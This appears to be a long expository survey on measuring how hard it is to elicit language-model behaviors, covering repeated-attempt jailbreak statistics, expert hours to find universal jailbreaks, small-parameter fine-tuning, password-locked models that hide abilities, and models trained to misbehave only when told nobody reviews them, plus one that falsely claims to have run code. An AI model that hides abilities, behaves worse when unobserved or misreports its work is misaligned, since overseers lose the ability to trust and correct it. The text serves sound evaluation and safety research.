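A poor optimizer makes a behavior seem to need a longer prompt than it does. One warning sign is a longer prompt that scores worse than a shorter one, as in the pathfinding task, since the extra vectors could in principle learn to have almost no effect. Others are a loss that is still falling when training ends and different results from different starting points. The error can be large. Tarasov and colleagues found that one vector could reproduce 335 tokens in SmolLM2-1.7B and 214 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When they confined the search to a small learned subspace, the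 figures rose to 957 and 697. Every vector in the subspace is also in the full space, so the gain came entirely from a better search.

The scoring method can make a behavior look easier to elicit than it is. Cramming experiments often use teacher forcing, which scores the model's prediction of each token given the correct tokens before it. Tarasov and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B got 99.0% of tokens right this way but only 0.2% when it continued from its own output. The few errors under teacher forcing were almost all in the first two tokens, so when the model continued from its own output, every later token followed from a wrong beginning. An average loss can hide the same problem, so a tester should also judge whole replies that the model writes.

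A prompt can also fit the training examples without producing the behavior in general. Sixty-four vectors of 512 numbers give the optimizer 32,768 numbers to adjust, enough to store the wanted replies to fifty particular poems. Such a prompt has a high success rate on those poems and a low one on poems held out of the search. Nordby computed all the reported losses on held-out data. That guards against memorized examples, but a prompt that supplies the behavior itself will still easily do well on held-out data.

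In the repetition task, the string was always the same and did not appear in the text before the prompt, so the vectors had to contain both the string and the instruction to repeat it. Searches over real tokens can also put part of the answer in the prompt. One of the unreadable prompts in *BayesPrompt* for the answer "Roger Federer" includes the fragment "Federawre". A simple check is to run the same search for an arbitrary behavior of similar complexity. If Clover needs four vectors to insult every poet and four to greet every poet in a language the tester has just invented, the first result is little evidence that Clover is disposed to be rude.

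## Counting attempts and search time

Searching for a short prompt requires a search program and often access to the model's weights. A visitor to a poetry website has neither, but can still resend the same prompt and hope for a different reply. In that case, the elicitation cost of a behavior is the number of attempts needed to produce it.

If a prompt produces the behavior with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. Sorrel insults a poet in one reply out of 10,000, so an even chance of seeing an insult takes about 6,900 attempts, the figure given earlier, since 0.9999^6,931 ≈ 0.5. A 90% chance takes about 23,000 attempts and a 99% chance about 46,000. For small p, an even chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, so each extra bit of surprisal doubles the number.

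### Why averages follow a power law

Under the formula, the failure rate for a single prompt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average failure rate over many prompts falls much more slowly. Brown and colleagues gave language models many attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues did the same with harmful requests. Both found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants. Once most items have succeeded, this quantity is almost equal to the failure rate (at a success rate of 95%, it is 0.051 and the failure rate is 0.05), so the failure rate also falls as a power of k. The many-shot curve has the same form, but k there counts demonstrations in the prompt rather than replies.

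In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trace the power law to differences between the prompts. For example, suppose a tester gives Clover 31 poems. Its chance of insulting the poet in any one reply is 1 in 10 for 16 of the poems, 1 in 100 for eight, 1 in 1,000 for four, 1 in 10,000 for two and 1 in 100,000 for the last. Each group has half as many poems as the one before, and the chance of an insult is ten times lower.

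After 100 replies to each poem, Clover has almost certainly insulted the first 16 poets. The second group has about 2.9 poems left without an insult (8 × 0.99^100). The third has 3.6, the fourth 2.0 and the last poem 1.0, for a total of 9.5. The table repeats the sum for other numbers of replies. Its last column gives the exponent of the power law that would connect each row to the one above.

| Replies per poem | Poems expected to remain without an insult | Exponent since the row above |
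|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | |
| 10 | 19.8 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 3.9 |

Between 10 and 1,000 replies, each tenfold increase removes roughly half of the remaining poems, because it uses up one group and the next is half the size. The number remaining therefore falls as a power law with an exponent of about 0.30. This halving would continue indefinitely if there were always another group of harder and rarer poems.

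Ignoring these differences would cause a large error. Clover's average chance of an insult over the 31 poems is 5.4% per reply. With that average, the formula for a single prompt predicts that 99.6% of the poets will have been insulted after 100 replies each, but the true figure is 69%.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general result that, for large k, the average failure rate after k attempts follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of single-attempt success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). For example, if every probability between 0 and 1 is equally common, this average is 1/(k + 1), so b is 1. A smaller b means that more of the prompts have success probabilities near zero.

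They checked this on existing data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The curve for each individual item was exponential, as it must be when attempts are independent. Most models had the required tail of very small probabilities, and their averages followed power laws. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, which had complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. It lacked this tail, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

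The exponent therefore describes a model together with a set of prompts. Adding a few nearly impossible requests to the set would lower the exponent even if the model stayed the same, so two exponents are comparable only if they were measured on the same prompts.

Estimating the exponent is hard because the prompts that determine it are the ones that never succeed in a test. With 1,000 replies per prompt, a tester can't tell a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million. The usual method fits a straight line to the average curve on log-log axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the prompts' success rates and require it to put the right share of prompts in the range too small to measure. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual method's, but real probabilities may not follow the chosen family of distributions.

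### An exponent that drifts

The most recent work, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), disputes the power law. Biroli sent each of 400 harmful requests 10,000 times, with small random changes, to two Qwen chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and measured how often they complied. The exponent, which would be constant under a power law, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

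Biroli attributes the rise to how difficulty varies across requests. The surprisal of compliance roughly followed a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power-law tail. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, which gives a fixed exponent only when the tail has the right shape. The two shapes look alike over a short range of attempts, which might be why earlier researchers saw a straight line.

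The number of requests in the test set also affects the curve. Once there have been enough attempts to break almost all the requests, the average depends on the single hardest one, whose curve is exponential. In the table for Clover, this happens after 100,000 replies, when the exponent jumps to 3.9. In Biroli's data, it jumped from about 2 to about 100. Smaller random subsets of the requests turned exponential earlier, as expected if the size of the set causes the change. Another group had attributed a change from a power law to an exponential to the models, but Biroli argues that the test set may be the cause.

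The dispute matters for extrapolation. Biroli fitted a five-parameter model to results from at most 100 attempts and used it to predict the failure rate at up to 10,000. Its predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models, while those of a method with a fixed exponent were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. The absolute rates are much less reliable. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of the replies as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers who checked replies from the smaller model agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags, against 79% of the second's. The exponent rose under both judges, so the drift is probably real, at least for these two small models.

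### Forecasting the worst queries

After many attempts per prompt, the average success rate across prompts depends on the hardest prompts, but much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries that elicit the behavior most easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates how likely the worst deployment queries are to elicit the behavior, using a test with far fewer queries than the deployment will receive.

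The method measures p, the probability of the behavior, for each test query and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores, it calculates the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these shares plotted against the scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this relationship to be linear for many distributions. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

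Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the surprisal of the behavior at the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that surprisal is 12 nats for the worst query in a hundred and 9 nats for the worst in a thousand. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast is 6.75 nats for the worst in ten thousand and about 5.1 for the worst in a hundred thousand. The behavior's probability at the worst query is therefore forecast to rise from about 1 in 8,100 in a test of a thousand queries to about 1 in 160 in a deployment of a hundred thousand.

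The main test used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries (500,000 in the third row of the table), then compared the forecasts with measured values. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

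| What they forecast | Average error | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the behavior for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a probability above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, with one reply per query (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten. The remaining 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method usually gives a fair estimate but is sometimes too far off to be useful. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. For a safety test, underestimating the probability is worse than overestimating it. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

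In most of these tests, the behavior was one exact output, whose probability can be computed with a single run of the model. The researchers also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling replies and looking for a key term anywhere in them. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, equivalent to a factor of about 1.5. Part of the improvement may come from the higher probabilities in this test, since a forecast can't be off by many powers of ten when both it and the true value are near 1.

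All of these forecasts assume that the model gets the same kind of queries in deployment as in the test. People who study the model's refusals and adjust their requests will break that assumption, as the paper acknowledges.

A company with millions of users can draw its test from their conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and counted violations. It forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI applied the method to the earlier GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This error is far smaller than those of the extrapolations, but the method counts violations directly, so it reveals little about a behavior too rare to appear in the sample.

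### Reaching rare behavior in stages

Direct sampling fails for rare behavior because almost none of the samples show it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) instead estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. It studies two harmless but expensive faults: replies of 20,000 tokens or more, and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. The prompts are 40-token strings that a random procedure picks using a second model's vocabulary.

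Their estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, shows the steps:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from the prompts behind that tenth, they made small random changes to get a new set, and kept a change only if the reply still had at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of these replies had at least 1,719.
3. They repeated the step from 1,719 tokens, which gave a threshold of 8,118.
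4. In the last set, where every reply had at least 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached 20,000.

The estimated frequency of very long replies is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 replies. The same number of direct samples would have contained about one, too few for an estimate. An ordinary prompt search could also have found very long replies, but it would not have shown how common they are.

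Eshra and colleagues estimate a probability rather than forecast a later measurement, so they report no forecast error. They tested the method against direct sampling in four cases, with five runs each. In every case, the average of the runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They do not claim the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those in the comparison. The estimates for commercial models have a further weakness, because the method assumes each prompt has one fixed reply, but these models sampled their replies at random.

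The result also depends heavily on the source of the prompts. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an over-long reply was 55% with prompts from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. In some cases, changing the source changed the estimate up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, and warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

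### Hours of expert search

Skilled people learn from each failure, so random attempts model them poorly, and working time is a more natural unit. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the hours its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The institute had found one for every system it tested.

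The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute (2025) reported that, within a single system, biological misuse took about 5 hours and other harmful content took 10 minutes. The Decoder reported that a later test, of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final version.

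Each of these figures comes from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. If specialists have the same chance of success in every hour they work, search times for two equally well-defended systems would differ by a factor of three or more in half of cases, and by a factor of 40 or more in about 5%. The difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours is therefore probably more than luck, but a difference between six and seven hours is not evidence that one system is harder to break.

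Search time also depends on what is already public. The 10-minute search used a known vulnerability, while the 7-hour search had to produce a new method. If someone published that method and nobody fixed the weakness, the next tester might need only minutes with the same model. The tester's skill matters too, and UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Its specialists may also have had help that outsiders lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off certain protections so they could test others separately.

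Software can replace hours of expert work with computing time. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Teams with and without this technique would report very different hours for the same system. A report of expert time should therefore include the number of people who searched, their prior knowledge, the software and access they had, and the length of the unsuccessful searches.

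OpenAI's recent figures use other units. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. This figure covers the whole search, whereas an elicitation cost would count only the computing used before the first success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts attempts. It reports how often the model gives no unsafe help across n attempts by attackers who adapt to its answers, and finds an improvement over earlier models. If the attempts were independent, this rate would be the average of (1 − p)^n across scenarios, so at large n the curve would mostly reflect the scenarios in which the model is hardest to break.

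### The model and the system around it

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that check conversations in the released product, so the card's figures are for the model alone. UK AISI's hours are for systems with several layers of protection. Only OpenAI's figures come close to measuring the model's disposition.

Bramble, the hypothetical model, insults a poet in one reply out of 200, so a visitor needs about 140 attempts for an even chance of an insult. If the website adds a filter that blocks 99% of insults, one gets through in every 20,000 replies on average, and the visitor needs about 13,900 attempts for the same chance. If the website also closes an account the first time the filter blocks an insult, each account has only a 1% chance of ever receiving one, and the visitor needs about 69 accounts for an even chance. The filter raises the elicitation cost a hundredfold, and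 the account closures mean that the cost must also be counted in accounts, but neither changes how often Bramble generates insults.

This makes it hard to say what the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours measures. UK AISI attributes the progress to several changes by companies, including safety training, which alters the model, and real-time monitoring, which doesn't. It found hardly any relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), and concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into defenses. The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes on one system is also hard to attribute to a difference in disposition, because some monitors cover only certain kinds of request.

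Safety filters can affect even measurements unrelated to safety. When Eshra and colleagues sent their random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's filter blocked 73% of them. Their estimate of how often the model writes 20,000 tokens therefore applies to the model and the filter together.

Some protections depend on both the model and the system around it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk. The refusals come from the model's weights, but the flag comes from the system, so a behavior may take more effort to elicit for one user than for another, even with the same prompts. To test the model, a tester should hold the flag fixed and report its setting. To test the product, the tester should use ordinary accounts with every filter running and count the accounts lost.

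## Counting changes to the model's weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train the model to show a behavior instead of searching for a prompt that brings it out. The elicitation cost is then the smallest amount of training that works, counted in training examples, trained parameters or bits. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting and fine-tuning as the two common ways to elicit an ability. In fine-tuning, gradient descent moves the model towards the behavior directly, so the tester doesn't need to know the right words. Nettle, the hypothetical model that turns rude at one obsolete word, could pass any number of prompt tests if no tester thought to try that word.

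Training a model to elicit a behavior changes the model being measured. Wolf and colleagues made the polite Llama 2 chat model ill-behaved by fine-tuning it on bad statements, but this isn't evidence that the original was rude. The usual answer is to look at how little training was needed, not at what the trained model does. Similarly, the force needed to break a wine glass is a fact about the glass, even though breaking it destroys it. This answer works only if the training was too slight to have taught the model the behavior.

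### Training a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. It measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. For example, if the pretrained model answers 20% of questions correctly and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, a partly trained model that scores 50% has closed half the gap.

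Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve described the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and across task formats and subject areas. The paper presents its counts as upper bounds.

A hundred parameters stored as 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. The parameters were chosen at random, so the choice carried no information about the task, and training can't have added more than 1,600 bits. Nobody could teach arithmetic from scratch in 200 characters, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. But some of the gap may have been due to format. A pretrained model capable of answering correctly can be marked wrong because it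 writes another question instead, and 200 characters are plenty to explain a format.

This argument is much weaker for dispositions. An instruction to insult every poet also fits into 200 characters, and any model able to write insults could follow it. A low parameter count would show that Clover could insult poets, which was already clear, but not that it had any tendency to.

Later work trained even fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to reduce the number of trained parameters, leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds the product of two thin matrices, together called an adapter, to each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thinnest adapter has 8,192 numbers, while the matrix has 16.8 million. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) devised a version with as few as one trained parameter.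 With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, the 8-billion-parameter size of Qwen2.5 reached 91% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. On harder math benchmarks, they recovered 90% of the improvement with a thousandth as many parameters.

The count depends on the ability, the training method and the model family. *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, a newsletter article about the paper, reports that reinforcement learning works much better than supervised learning at such small sizes. A likely reason is that a reward depends only on whether the model's answer was right, while training on a written solution also trains the model to imitate someone else's wording. The article adds that Qwen2.5 models often need about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3 models for comparable results. Morris and colleagues do not establish why. A tester who found such a difference between Clover and Thistle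 could not assume that it came from their dispositions.

Counts of training examples have the same problem. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse, although their loss on held-out text fell. This doesn't show that the smaller models lacked the ability, because a failure to elicit an ability with one kind of training doesn't rule out success with another. Morris and colleagues got a large effect in a model of about 7 or 8 billion parameters by training 13 parameters, using a reward and mostly easier problems.

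The kind of training also does not show whether the model already had an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised training on good examples can teach a model behavior it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behavior that was already available.

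### Excess description length

Parameter counts say how much information training could have added, but not how much it did add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure the second quantity from the training record. Their training examples consist of an input and a label, which is the answer the model should give. The calculation has three steps:

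1. Before the model trains on each example, record the surprisal of its label. Add these up over the first pass through the data.
2. Finish training, with further passes if they help, and measure the final model's average surprisal on new examples of the same kind.
3. Multiply that average by the number of training examples, and subtract the result from the first total.

As a formula, the excess description length (EDL) is

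EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the surprisal of label i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average surprisal on new examples.

Suppose a developer trains Clover to answer each poem with the single word "doggerel", using four poems. The final model has an average surprisal of 0.5 bits on new poems.

| Example | Probability of the label before training on it | Surprisal (bits) | Final model's average (bits) | Excess (bits) |
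|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The EDL is 6 bits. Donoway and colleagues explain the first total with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model. Bob has the poems but not the labels. Alice sends him the labels one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, and both train their copies on each label after she sends it. Her whole message takes 8 bits, and Bob ends up with the trained model without receiving its weights. Encoding the labels of four new poems with the final model would still take about 2 bits, so they count the other 6 as information the model absorbed.

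A small EDL can also mean that the model learned almost nothing. If the label's surprisal had stayed at 4 bits for all four poems and then fallen to 3.5 bits on new ones, the EDL would have been only 2 bits. EDL therefore has to be compared with the drop in surprisal, which is 3.5 bits per poem for 6 bits absorbed in the table, and 0.5 bits per poem for 2 bits absorbed in this second case.

### Eliciting or teaching

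Donoway and colleagues expect EDL to differ depending on whether training elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. When training elicits an ability, total EDL should be small compared with the improvement, and EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows. When training teaches a new ability, total EDL should be large, and EDL per example may rise before it falls.

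Two of their toy models show why. In the first, a model already has eight equally likely ways to respond, each giving a different answer to the first question. The first label has a surprisal of 3 bits and identifies the right one, after which the model makes no mistakes. The EDL therefore stays at 3 bits however many examples follow.

In the second, the task has K separate facts, and the model knows a fact once it has seen one example of it. Knowing a fact lowers the surprisal of its label by Δ bits. After n random examples, the EDL per example is approximately

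(KΔ/n)·[1 − (1 + n/K)·e^(−n/K)].

As long as few facts are known, the final model fails on most new questions, so little of its training data counts as absorbed. The table uses 100 facts of 10 bits each.

| Training examples | Eliciting: EDL per example (bits) | Teaching: EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 1.0 |

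The teaching curve peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact, and its total EDL approaches 1,000 bits. Both curves fall after the peak, so a tester needs training sets of several sizes.

Another toy model uses random labels. Nothing learned from them helps with new examples, so the expected EDL is zero even if the model memorizes every label. Shuffling the labels in a real experiment should therefore remove nearly all of the EDL, which makes it a useful control.

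These calculations show how EDL responds to learning curves that Donoway and colleagues assumed, not that real networks learn in these ways. They describe the toy models as conceptual illustrations. The rising curve isn't unique to teaching. When surprisal falls slowly and evenly, each model along the way is only slightly better than the one before, and the EDL per example rises. A very small learning rate could produce this pattern in a model that already had the ability, and so could learning an answer format. Donoway and colleagues write in the main text that format learning may make EDL per example fall at first, but in the appendix they work out a case where it rises.

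One of the paper's explanations also mistakenly states that a label can provide a lot of information, on average, about which rule is correct even when the label has little entropy (average surprisal). The average information cannot exceed the label's entropy. If one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the rest predict "no", a "yes" provides 3 bits, but "yes" is the right answer only one time in eight, and the average over both labels is 0.54 bits. The main idea still holds, because one lucky example can reveal a great deal.

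Donoway and colleagues preview evidence from real models that appears in a companion paper, apparently *Bits That Count*. According to the preview, the two patterns appeared in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most convincing test, teaching a model multiplication beforehand changed a later task from the teaching pattern to the eliciting pattern and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had the ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to produce a large part of its best performance.

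The preview also gives a threshold for how much information each trained parameter can absorb before a small adapter does worse than full fine-tuning. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for eliciting and more than 1 bit for teaching. Eliciting therefore needs more parameters for each bit. Absorbing 1,000 bits takes 10,000 parameters at 0.1 bits per parameter, but only 1,000 at 1 bit per parameter. Eliciting needs fewer parameters overall only because it requires so much less information. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the thresholds.

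EDL was designed for abilities, which a model may lack. Clover can already insult a poet, so training it to do so would probably look like elicitation even if it had no tendency to be rude. Whether training or a prompt reveals such a tendency or creates it is a separate question.

### The length of an adapting program

Demonstrations, prompts and trained parameters are hard to compare, but a computer program can contain any of them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to define task complexity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, it is

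C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : the score of P with access to θ is at least δ }.

P is any program that can use the model. Its length is measured in bits and doesn't include the model's weights. If the score is the share of poets whom Clover insults, this is an elicitation cost measured in program length.

In practice, the program is a Python script, and any standard software libraries it uses don't count toward its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build three kinds of script. One contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, another contains adapter weights, and the third contains a prompt. In their outlines, the scripts with examples and prompts use the model to decompress the stored text, so predictable text takes less space than gibberish. The length of the shortest script they find that reaches the target score is an upper bound on the length needed.

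Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following in SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. According to the abstract, adapting a model often takes just a few kilobytes. The figure in the introduction is 151 kilobytes for strong performance on some of the tasks. The amount depends on the score required, so they plot score against program length instead of choosing a single threshold.

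They also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. Pretrained models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. After post-training, the models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

This result complicates the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training merely brings out existing knowledge. If a pretrained model needs another gigabyte of instructions to reach a score, post-training may have supplied much of what was missing. However, a much shorter program may exist.

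Program length also ignores computing time and the effort of finding the program. A one-kilobyte script that fine-tunes the model for a week therefore counts as an easier way to elicit a behavior than a two-kilobyte prompt that works at once. Pass's measure of prompt value would include that week of computing.

### Models with a known hidden ability

A tester who fails to elicit an ability from an ordinary model can't tell whether the model lacks it or the method was too weak. Researchers can check a method by trying it on a model in which they have hidden an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password.

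Fine-tuning on a few high-quality answers was often enough to fully recover the locked ability. It could also unlock other abilities that the researchers had hidden behind the same password or a different one. When the researchers could grade the model's answers but had no good ones to train on, reinforcement learning still often worked. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good examples, which could be a problem when a model is better at a task than the people writing the examples.

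These locks may have been unusually easy to break. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025) built a more resistant version with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it attempts the hidden task. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods generally helped.

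A tester limited to prompting could not have elicited the programming ability, and might have reported that the model didn't have it. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. But recovering an ability that is known to be there tests only half of what a measurement needs. The measurement must also distinguish between models, and a method that produced the same performance in every model would recover the ability without doing so.

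### Hidden tendencies and control models

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, added the missing controls and tested tendencies rather than abilities. They trained five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by praising flawed reasoning or leaving out an obvious danger, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. The other model, the control, behaved well whatever its instructions said.

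Ten prompting methods, each with 100 replies per model, brought out the misbehavior equally often in the models that had the hidden behavior and in their paired controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 100 steps on 450 blatant examples of the misbehavior, without the instructions that triggered it, and updated only a random share of the parameters. When they updated 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behavior learned it faster than its control in all five pairs.

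The result depended on the share of parameters trained. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behavior. The gap between the models was widest at 3% to 10% for most behaviors, but a tester has to try several shares to find it. These results support the objection to using training as a measurement, because unrestricted fine-tuning erased the difference the researchers wanted to see. Even a few per cent can be millions of parameters, which is far too many to rule out that training supplied the behavior, so the only evidence is the comparison with the control.

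Some behaviors are harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues divide the score after limited training by the score after training all the parameters. If limited training brings a model to 40 out of 100 and full training brings it to 80, the ratio is 0.5.

They also tested models in which nobody had planted the behavior. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it recovered this behavior with 15% to 25% of an adapter's parameters, while two control models did not. In a second experiment, 5% was enough for distress, so the number can vary widely between experiments even for the same model and behavior. In that experiment, Gemma needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds constantly. An earlier prompt search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio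 was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

A good control is hard to find for a real model. Different model families can need very different numbers of trained parameters, as with Qwen and Llama, so Gemma might have learned distress faster for reasons unrelated to its tendencies. Comparing behaviors within one model avoids that problem, but post-training probably discourages outbursts and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code, which could make them slower to learn whether or not the model has a hidden tendency. The matched pairs are the cleanest comparison, but the researchers had already trained one model in each pair on the misbehavior and the other on good replies to the same prompts.

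The method can also miss a behavior. One of the five planted behaviors was laziness, where the model stops partway through a list of tasks. When Kane and colleagues trained all five misbehaving models on all five sets of examples, none learned laziness easily at 5%, not even the one that already had it. They have not established how often the method misses a hidden behavior or reports one that isn't there, or compared it with other auditing methods under realistic conditions.

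A tester needs examples of the behavior, but they need not match it exactly. Kane and colleagues could detect the planted behaviors in seven models from a separate collection, AuditBench, using examples that were only related to those behaviors. For a model trained to be skeptical of AI legislation, they used replies that dismissed internal safety checks. They had selected these seven models partly because the planted behavior was clear, so subtler ones may be harder to detect. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior, so if Nettle learned rudeness suspiciously fast, the tester would still have to search for the obsolete word.

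## Telling whether a prompt revealed a disposition or supplied it

Kane and colleagues could recognize a hidden tendency because each of their misbehaving models had a matched control, which a tester prompting an ordinary model rarely has. When Clover insults a poet after two hundred demonstrations, the demonstrations may have revealed rudeness already in the model or put it there. Some writers doubt that this distinction is meaningful.

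### The skeptical argument

A language model continues text in kind, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) bases its account of chat systems on this ability to "carry on in the same vein." If a prompt with a long enough run of examples of almost any behavior makes a model produce more of it, the prompt will work whether or not the model already had the disposition, so the result can't show which was the case.

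Suppose that after the two hundred demonstrations, a rude model insults the poet in 98% of replies and a polite one in 95%. Seeing an insult then multiplies the odds that the model is rude by only 98/95, or about 1.03. After the mild sentence that provoked Thistle, the rates might be 40% and 0.1%, so seeing one insult would multiply the odds by 400.

So far this objection applies only to long prompts, but Shanahan and colleagues go further. Taking the simulator view, they discuss users who coax threats or abuse out of a chat system and believe they have exposed its real nature. They agree that such a conversation shows the model can support disagreeable characters, having learned from text that covers good and bad human behavior. But they deny that there is a true character underneath, and write that "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, an easy cue such as Thistle's mild sentence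 reveals no more of a true self than a laborious one.

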